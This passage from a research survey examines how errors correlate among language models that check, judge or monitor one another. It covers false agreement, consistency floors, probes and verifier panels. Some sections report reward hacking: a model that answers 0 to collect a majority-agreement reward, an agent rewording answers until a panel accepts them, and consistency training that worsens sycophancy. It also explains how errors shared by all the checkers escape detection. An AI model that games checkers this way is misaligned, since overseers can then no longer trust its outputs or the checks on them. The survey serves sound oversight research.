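This overlap in mistakes biases models that judge other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

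Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without favouritism. When they used one model's answers as the key for marking others, wrong answers that matched the key counted as right, and right answers that didn't match it counted as wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A checker with this flaw admits false claims to the belief store and keeps out true claims that contradict its own mistakes.

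### Forecasts and numerical estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so two models make the same mistake when they miss in the same direction by a similar amount. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs of models, averaging 0.77. The average was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

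The 0.77 correlation overstates what the models have in common, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities that are unrelated to each other and to the truth, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions where half the answers are yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. A fair comparison with people would need people's errors on the same 568 questions.

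Numerical estimates avoid this problem because the true values vary but aren't surprising. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. It measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varies from run to run.

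Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies between draws. Suppose the true value is 1,000 and three draws give 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000. Their geometric mean is about 31,000, which is steadier than a single draw but still 31 times too high. In the experiment, most of the error persisted across draws. Across the questions, the errors of two draws from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of draws from different models correlated at 0.591. Combining thirty draws from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the models had not consistently erred in one direction on each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

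Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within teams of five had shrunk by 93%, but the persistent error had not changed. A system that treats agreement after discussion as evidence would have become much more confident with almost no gain in accuracy.

Mixing models helped a little. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

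### How many opinions a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts these correlations into an effective number of opinions. The average of *n* independent errors, each with variance *v*, has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation *c*, the variance of the average is instead *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*. Independent opinions would match that variance if their number were

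*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

For thirty draws that correlate at 0.906, the effective number is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30/27.27 = 1.10. If the assistant asks itself thirty times which database the shop uses, it may get thirty identical answers and hardly more information than from one. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*c*, which even a very large panel cannot exceed.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An error was any label that differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.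 The result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on a test of which of two chatbot replies is better. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if the judges were independent. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between wrong labels on the other 22. The 29 are the dangerous ones for an agent, because the votes give no sign of a problem. They made up 9.1% of the 319 unanimous pairs, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous pairs and only 63.1% of the rest.

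Kohli found that the panel was about as accurate as its best member on the first set of sentences (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on the second (77.7% against 84.2%). *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses language models to label data for online shops, used a panel of 21 configurations, some of which shared a model family but had different prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the same formula the panel was worth about 2.6 votes, yet it beat every individual judge. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be useful, particularly when nobody knows beforehand which judge is best.

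| Opinions | Number | Error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates, one model | 30 | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Numerical estimates, different models | 30 | 0.591 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Forecasts, three models | 3 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Kohli's judges | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| *SynthAVE*'s judges | 21 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 2.78 |

The rows are hard to compare because the correlations come from different tasks and use different definitions of an error, and the forecasting correlation includes the shared surprises. The 60% agreement on Helm has no row because it isn't a correlation. Each number also depends on the mix of questions. A panel worth two votes on ambiguous sentences might be worth a different number on database settings.

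### Why the errors coincide

If the answer key is wrong and every model answers correctly, the models all appear to make the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions on which the models agreed closely with each other but differed from the key by a factor of at least 30, and found 29 out of 529. They could check four of these independently, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 questions lowered the models' typical shared error by only 5.3%.

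Kohli's answer key is more open to doubt, because annotators often disagree about how two sentences relate. When all nine judges were wrong about the same pair, about half of their answers were "contradiction" where the human majority had chosen another label. The models may apply that label more broadly than the annotators did. However, the judges' errors correlated even more strongly, at 0.44, on the test with chatbot replies, where the answers were fixed in advance. On the sentence pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

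Another possibility is that some items are hard for any reader, human or machine. Kohli used disagreement among the annotators to measure difficulty and estimated that the panel would have been 94% accurate if the judges had voted independently at each level of difficulty. Its actual accuracy was 72%. Differences in difficulty accounted for 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Goel and colleagues likewise found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. These results count against difficulty as the main cause, but Kohli's measure covers only what is hard for people, so a question that people find easy and every language model finds hard would look like a shared bias.

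Shared training text could produce such questions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, and nearly four-fifths of those answers were "yes". Since the companies work separately, Fukui argues that the models learned the same distorted picture from the same written record. However, the answer key is Fukui's own database, and 44% of the shared errors concern whether people used a script for religion, which is open to interpretation. Most of the other shared errors were also a wrong "yes", but a general tendency to answer yes would have the same effect.

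Spiro suggests that some of the errors may come from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus were biased on much the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure is based on only five subject areas and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of these studies tested the idea directly by training similar models on separate collections of text and comparing their errors.

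The assistant and its checker may well have learned the same habits of guessing, such as assuming PostgreSQL when there is little evidence. They are unlikely to have learned the same false fact about this shop's database, because no training text describes the shop.

### Knowledge that a model fails to apply

A checker may pass a false claim because it holds the same false belief, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has that would expose the error. Correcting a shared false belief takes new information, but asking the question differently may be enough to bring out knowledge the model already has. In some cases, the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested needed only a different question, since the models behind them could recognise a document as misleading when they saw it alone.

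*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two causes by changing who appeared to have made a mistake. Tsui put the same wrong answer to a question, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, in the same words either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it can't be lacking the knowledge.

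Tsui defines the blind spot by dividing a model's accuracy after an error that appears to be its own by its accuracy after a user's error, then subtracting the result from 1. For example, a model that recovers the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 28.4% of the time after an error that appears to be its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.284/0.8 = 64.5%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

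Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples usually used to train models to answer users, which contain hardly any self-corrections. Examples written by reasoning models contain many, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. The 89.3% reduction applies only to answers that were already wrong, and a prompt that makes a model doubt itself could also make it abandon correct answers.

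Tsui inserted most of these errors deliberately, and some were trivial. When models saw errors they had actually made and failed to correct, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or for some other reason, and the test can't distinguish these. The assistant could easily have a fresh copy of the same model review each note as if a stranger had written it, but on these figures the review would miss about nine in ten real mistakes.

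### When a checker's bias stays in memory

Replacing a biased checker leaves the notes it approved in the store. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether such a bias reaches later agents. One agent wrote four answers to each task, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to save. A second agent then worked on new tasks with these saved answers in its memory. Liu compared the second agent's behaviour with that of an agent whose saved answers were chosen by an unbiased evaluator.

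The Wasserstein distance between the two agents' scores measures the effect of the bias. It is roughly how far one set of scores has to shift, on average, to match the other, and it is 0 if the bias has no effect. With DeepSeek V4-Chat and a memory that kept the saved answers without loss, the distance was 13.18. When a language model merged and summarised the memories first, the distance fell to 2.03, presumably because summaries are short whatever the length of the original. So the compression that strips hedges from notes can also remove a length bias.

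The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro showed no such effect (a distance of 0.00), and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single exploratory run. An evaluator that favoured references to authority, such as "studies show", also had no measurable effect in 15 controlled runs. In most of those runs, the candidate answers received similar scores however many such phrases they contained, so the evaluator may never have introduced a bias for the memory to pass on. The paper's abstract reports a much larger figure for authority, but it comes from one early run that Liu could not reproduce.

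The comparison between models used only 12 tasks to build the memory and 6 to test it, and it examined a stylistic preference for long answers rather than a false belief about something like a database. Still, the experiment identifies a way for two checks to share an error even when they run months apart and use different models. If the shop's first checker tended to approve notes that mention PostgreSQL and reject those that mention MySQL, its replacement would judge each new claim against a store made up mostly of PostgreSQL notes.

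## Can a check catch an error that it shares with the agent?

Suppose the shop has moved to MySQL, the assistant's notes still list PostgreSQL, and a second model reviews the notes and accepts them. A system that investigates a claim only when the two models disagree will miss the error. Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. They worked out what determines how often it happens, how much of it a system can detect without knowing which claims are true, and whether probes or a more varied set of models would reduce it.

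### The arithmetic of false agreement

Suppose two models judge the same large set of false claims. The first accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second accepts a share *p*₂. For each claim, *E*₁ is 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it rejects it, and *E*₂ is the same for the second model. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average over the set is the rate of false agreement, FA.

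The covariance of the two errors is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − *p*₁*p*₂. It also equals the correlation ρ (rho) times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. FA can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because a model can't share more errors than it makes.

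Suppose the assistant accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the assistant accepts 100, and the checker's value depends on how many of those 100 it rejects.

| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Assistant's errors the checker catches | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75 | 25 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50 | 50 |

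The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, yet ten times as many errors get past it in the last row as in the first. A benchmark that reports only the checker's accuracy therefore leaves out much of what designers need to know. But every quantity in the formula is a rate over false claims, so measuring any of them requires knowing which claims are false.

### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues avoid part of this problem by pairing each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the first statement is that 61 is less than 72, and the second is that 61 is greater than 72. A model judges each statement separately. If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one, and an observer can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error on the false one. The fraction of pairs on which this happens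 is the consistency floor, and false agreement can't be lower than that.

A model can also accept the false statement and reject the true one, which the paper calls a flip. A flip is as wrong as accepting both, but the two answers are consistent. If two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true statement in 6 of those 10, false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. We can be certain of the 6 errors without an answer key, but the other 4 look the same as agreement on the truth.

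For the assistant's note, a valid complement is "The shop doesn't use PostgreSQL". "The shop uses MySQL" isn't valid because the shop might use both databases or neither, so a model could accept both statements and be right. In the experiments, the complements came from the structure of the datasets. A running agent would have to generate them, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a badly formed pair.

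### Swapping the truth

No other calculation on the same answers could find the other 4 errors. Suppose the assistant and the checker both accept "The shop uses PostgreSQL" and both reject its complement. They are both right if the shop still uses PostgreSQL and both wrong if it has switched to another database. The four verdicts are the same either way, so any formula that uses only the verdicts must give the same result.

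The swap works separately for every pair on which the two models accept exactly one statement in common. If the models in the example accepted a common statement on 95 of the 100 pairs, their verdicts would fit any rate of false agreement from 6% to 95%. More verdicts do not narrow this range without an assumption about which claims are true or how errors arise. Gorbett and colleagues tried a standard method from 1979 that assumes independent errors and estimates each model's error rate from patterns of agreement. On claims about film reviews, its estimated ceiling on false agreement was below the actual rate for about two-thirds of model pairs, because it counted shared mistakes as correct answers.

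The argument also applies to activations. An agent's activations would be the same if different claims were true, so a probe can learn to tell true claims from false ones only from labelled examples. Those examples have to resemble the claims it will later judge.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, uses disagreement between checkers to detect when at least one is too inaccurate. If two checkers disagree on 20 of 100 true-or-false notes, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made 10 or more errors. An alarm set to require 95% accuracy should go off, though it doesn't show which checker is at fault. If the checkers agree on all 100 notes, the alarm stays silent whether they are both right every time or both wrong every time.

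### Errors common to a whole panel

Many checkers give scores instead of verdicts. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a matching limit for them in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They treat each judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If every judge rates a particular answer two points too high, the scores are the same as accurate judges would give an answer that is two points better. We therefore can't distinguish an error common to all the judges from quality using the scores alone.

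Disagreement among judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a common part with variance *C* and an individual part with variance *U*, all independent of each other. With *J* judges, the average score has an error variance of *C* + *U*/*J*. The expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared deviation of the scores from their average, is *U*(*J* − 1)/*J*, which doesn't depend on *C*.

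| Panel of four judges | *C* | *U* | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly common errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Mostly individual errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The panel whose judges seem almost unanimous has nearly three times the error variance of the panel whose judges disagree more. A rule that sends a claim to a person only when the judges disagree would send few claims from the first panel, even though those claims need review more.

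Shared errors do more damage when an agent can keep trying. If the agent produces *K* versions of an answer and submits the one with the highest average score, normally distributed errors can inflate that score by up to √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* is the error variance of the average. For the first panel, this limit rises from 1.1 points with 2 versions to 2.5 points with 32. An assistant that rewords a rejected note until the panel accepts it is running this kind of search, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

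In an audit of real panels, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models (models trained to score answers) were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. But they had to use another model's scores to measure quality, and they show that random errors in such scores look exactly like errors the panel shares, so the true figure may be higher.

### Consistent checkers and the floor

The consistency floor only counts errors that show up as contradictions. A checker trained to give opposite answers to opposite claims seldom contradicts itself, so nearly all its errors are flips, where it gets both the claim and its opposite wrong. Its floor is therefore close to zero whatever its real error rate.

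Gorbett and colleagues tested this by training some probes on the original claims alone and others on both claims of each pair. They used difference-of-averages and logistic regression probes. The table gives the percentage of false agreement that the floor certified.

| Claims | Difference of averages, one claim | Both claims | Logistic regression, one claim | Both claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
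| Simple facts | 81 | 77 | 98 | 48 |
| Questions about a passage | 20 | 5 | 62 | 37 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 46 | 21 | 60 | 39 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 32 | 34 | 59 | 37 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the floor certified a smaller share when the probe had trained on both claims. This means that more of the errors those probes shared were undetectable by the test, not necessarily that the probes made more errors. For difference-of-averages probes on questions about a passage, both probes flipped in 73% of false agreements.

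Developers may also come to train language models for self-consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they should, since faults such as sycophancy become visible only when someone compares a model's answers to related questions. They would combine this with training on correct answers or outside rewards, because a model can also become consistent in trivial ways.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. It received the full reward both times. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had reported the same pattern, in which the reward for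 agreement rose sharply as accuracy on new questions collapsed.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses this kind of training mathematically for a single question. Exploration here means any term that keeps the model's answers varied. With too little of it, the paper's simplified model almost always settles on the answer that was most common at the start. More exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples. But if it treats all answers alike, it doesn't change which are more common, so a wrong answer that starts out most common stays that way. An assistant that began by guessing PostgreSQL 60% of the time and MySQL 40% would end up favouring PostgreSQL whichever was correct.

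*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven methods of consistency training to open models that had been given deliberate faults. Across 108 such models, the training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but it made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy. The paper suggests that training a model to agree with itself removes brittle faults but reinforces coherent ones. A checker that always sides with the developer would have a coherent fault, and it would be hard to catch with the floor because siding with the developer on a claim usually means rejecting its complement.

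### Probes, model families and accuracy

To measure false agreement directly, Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets of claims with known answers. The models came from five families and had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The tests gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. For each claim, the researchers measured the probability a model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and separately applied a linear probe to the model's activations to get a second judgment.

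At their usual threshold, both text outputs in a pair accepted the same 30.2% of false claims. Much of this overlap came from a tendency to answer "Yes", so the researchers raised the threshold until each output accepted as many claims as the corresponding probe. Here are the results for the difference-of-averages probes, as percentages of all false claims.

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
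| Overlap expected from independent errors | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| False agreement | 13.3 | 9.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer, but their errors were about as correlated as those of the outputs (0.28 for probes, 0.25 for outputs). When the more accurate of two probes was wrong, the other disagreed with it only about 40% of the time. Probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on questions designed around popular misconceptions, but made no real difference on simple facts. Unlike the outputs, the probes were trained on labelled claims, so the comparison supports using probes in practice but doesn't show that activations contain more independent evidence.

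Designers often choose a checker from a different model family in the hope that it will make different mistakes. With the same probes, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic regression, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across them, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from about 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but family is a poor guide to choosing them.

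The formula explains why. If two models each accept 15% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, they will both accept the same false claim 6.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this false agreement rate to 5.6%. But if the less correlated partner accepts 20% of false claims, the rate is 6.7%, almost as high as before. Likewise, in the experiments on simple facts, the least correlated pair of models had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, while the best pair had 0.6%.

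Designers should therefore test candidate checkers on claims like the ones their agent handles, and count the errors each checker shares with the agent. The shop would learn more from a test on a few hundred notes about software projects whose databases are known than from the names of the companies that made the models.

### Searching among the agreed claims

The floor shows that some agreed claims are false but identifies only the self-contradictory ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims both had accepted, putting likely false agreements first. They scored it with AUROC, which here is the chance that a false agreement ranks above a correct one. They also tried a much simpler score, the margin, which flags claims that at least one probe only narrowly accepted.

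| Method | Labels needed, besides those for the probes | AUROC, difference of averages | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, tested on the kind of claims it trained on | Claims of that kind | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector, tested on a new dataset | Claims of other kinds | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Margin | None | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector can save a reviewer much work on claims like those it was trained on. For simple facts, checking the 10% of agreed claims it ranks highest would uncover 78% of the false agreements. This fell to 38% when the detector had trained only on the other datasets, and in 67 of 428 such tests it ranked claims worse than chance. The margin needs no extra labels and did better than the detector on new data with both types of probe.

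Combining the two models' activations didn't help, since a detector that used only the better model's activations slightly outperformed one that used both. Ordinary truth probes trained by logistic regression reached 0.90 on the same task. Shared errors apparently produce no distinctive pattern across the two models' activations, and a more accurate detector is the best way to find them. This is discouraging for the assistant, because a detector for its notes would need labelled examples from the shop, and anyone who could supply them could correct the notes directly.

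### How far the results reach

The models in these experiments judged fixed claims, most of them short or based on a supplied passage. None of them ran as an agent, kept a memory or reviewed another model's writing, where Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more. All 15 were open-weight models, and the six that could reason at length were tested with that mode off. The proof about swapped truth values holds for any model, but the percentages may differ for other models.

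Reasoning seems to make a model's errors less frequent but more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, changing only whether reasoning was on. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems they got wrong more than half the time shrank by a factor of 2.7 on average. The study compared repeated answers from the same model, so it remains open whether reasoning also makes different models' errors more alike.

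### What each check can still expose

The table below sorts the checks that an epistemic immune system might use, based on these results. In each row, the assistant and any model that helps with the checking believe the same false claim.

| Check | Shared errors it can expose | Shared errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Source types, trust ceilings, taint tracking | A guess or a web page that both models find convincing | A false or outdated statement from a trusted source |
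| Consistency rules and the Martingale Score | Contradictions, and confidence that drifts in a predictable direction | A steady belief that fits the agent's other beliefs |
| Repeated sampling | Wrong answers that vary | The same wrong answer every time |
| Truth probes | A claim that the model asserts but represents as false | A claim that the model represents as true |
| A larger panel of models | Errors that at least one member doesn't make | Errors that every member makes |
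| Comparison with related memories | A false note outnumbered by sound ones | False notes that support each other |
| Late answers from the world | Any error whose consequences someone observes | Claims that nobody ever tests |
| Retraction | Recorded conclusions drawn from an exposed error | Everything, until another check exposes the first error |

Rules about sources have an advantage here because they can work without judging whether a claim is plausible. Software that blocks a web page from overwriting a note doesn't read the page, so it blocks the page even if two language models both find it plausible. Similarly, a label that marks the "database expert" tool as a generator is still correct when the assistant would have made the same guess as the tool. The advantage shrinks wherever the rules rely on a model's judgement. For example, a model that sets the weights in Ouyang and Hou's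 derivation graph may give too little weight to the web page behind a note it already believes.

Repeated sampling is much worse at detecting stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in its default reply and in all 15 further samples. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a detector based on how much the samples differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied but 0.46 for stable ones, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but as many stable ones or more. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its results on graduate-level science questions, and that 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT and Claude models also shared some of the confident errors more often than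 chance would explain.

Probes lose less on stable errors. In the same test by Tan and colleagues, a probe trained on the science questions scored 0.92 for varying errors and 0.79 for stable ones. Adding the activations of a second model that read the same answers raised the score for stable errors to 0.87. Gorbett and colleagues found that a second model's activations add nothing, but the two experiments looked at different errors. Tan and colleagues included every stable error of the first model, and most of those were not shared. For one pair of models, only 9.6% of the first model's stable errors were also stable errors of the second. Gorbett and colleagues kept only claims that both models had accepted, which removes the cases where a second opinion is useful. A second model can therefore help a lot with the assistant's own stable errors without helping with the errors they share.

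Judges on a panel can agree because they share a bias, so agreement between them is the wrong thing to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models and people as judges of how various models behave. The language models' ratings tended to match the way each model described itself, but the human ratings of the same behaviour didn't. Adding more language models to the panel would not remove such a bias.

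Answers that arrive later can expose an error no matter how many models share it, provided that the answers come from outside the models. Suppose the assistant holds 100 notes at 90% confidence and 80 of them are true. A second model checks the notes and accepts all 80 true ones and 10 of the 20 false ones. The measured accuracy is 90%, so the expected calibration error appears to be 0 when it is really 0.10, and a CUSUM detector run on these verdicts would on average show no decline. If each note were tested and the detector used replies from live servers and the results of test runs instead, it would record all 20 failures.

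## Where can independent evidence come from?

A live server's reply is independent of the assistant because the assistant's training doesn't determine which program runs on the server. But a server's reply could settle only a few of the assistant's beliefs. For the rest, evidence has to come from another copy of the same model, a different model, a tool, a later outcome or a person. The dependence of these sources on the assistant's model ranges from complete, for a second copy, to almost none, for a person who inspects the server.

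### The same model in another role

The easiest checker to set up is another copy of the agent's model with different instructions. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) built such a system, VerifyAgent, to compare research hypotheses with published papers. One copy of DeepSeek-R1-32B, the Advocate, looks for evidence in favour of each claim, and another, the Skeptic, looks for flaws. Neither sees the other's arguments. A third copy, the Arbitrator, then marks the claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown.

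The opposed roles made the copies' claims less similar in meaning. Their similarity score averaged 0.852 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.918 in a debate between copies with matching instructions. That is still slightly above the threshold at which VerifyAgent treats the roles as merged and reruns them.

Giving copies of the same model different prompts doesn't guarantee that they make different errors. The cited text didn't properly support 21.7% of claims with VerifyAgent and 25.9% with a single copy that criticised its own work. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 61% of the time (p = 0.61). With only 40 hypotheses, the test could have missed a real improvement. Eze did not try giving the roles to different models.

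After each round, VerifyAgent divides the number of claims whose status or confidence has changed by the total number of claims, and stops if the result is below 0.10. In 36 of 40 runs the result was zero after one round, because the simulated researcher answered every question by saying it had nothing to add. More than three-quarters of the runs ended with over 30% of the claims unresolved. Because the rule measures stability, an Advocate and a Skeptic that both firmly believe the shop uses PostgreSQL would stop at once, even if the shop doesn't use it.

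Hiding the agent's earlier work from the second copy seems more useful than giving it a new role. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the same models to write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written by a fresh copy that saw only the task description caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests did not make up for seeing the faulty code. The number of tests didn't explain the difference, since some less effective methods produced far more tests.

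More varied instructions can also uncover more errors, but they can make checkers reject correct work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a set of specialised prompts helped small models find most of the reasoning errors in proofs but also led them to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Training several copies of a checker from different random starting points adds little. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports gains of 1.15 to 2.58 percentage points over the average single copy.

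### A different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a checker improves an agent's answers when the agent retries until the checker accepts one. This improvement, called verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the agent's answers that are right. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If the checker resembles the agent and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 9 points.

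Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checkers in other families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the agent's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Gorbett and colleagues found that model family had only a small effect on false agreement, but they used bare claims, while Lu and colleagues had checkers read another model's answers, where familiar reasoning can mislead them. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in logic and mathematics than in factual recall. Checking a recalled fact, such as which database the shop uses, takes about the same knowledge as producing it.

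Designers can use a checker's past errors to decide how much its vote should count. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often than chance pairs of models failed on the same questions, giving more weight to easy questions. Pairs with more of these joint failures tended to judge each other's answers too generously.

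They then combined the votes of three judges on new questions. A simple majority was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors raised it to 88.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from weighting by accuracy. With only three judges, two of them from OpenAI, there was little room to find a more independent combination.

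Recent models may differ more in their errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, partly because GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks and the other two were permissive. Strict checkers err mostly by rejecting good work and permissive ones by accepting bad work, so their errors rarely coincide. Catching false beliefs depends on how often checkers wrongly accept the same claims, and that overlap could be higher.

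Any such measurement also goes out of date. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a fixed set of tests let through more incorrect programs from more capable models, and recommends measuring the checker again whenever the model it checks changes. Forecasts that assumed two models fail independently overstated the gain from mixing them by 2.81 points on average and by as much as 7.

### Tools that compute or measure

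An agent can get independent evidence from tools such as calculators and thermometers, whose output doesn't depend on which answer sounds plausible. Proof checkers are an especially impressive example. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people verified it. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that wording, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

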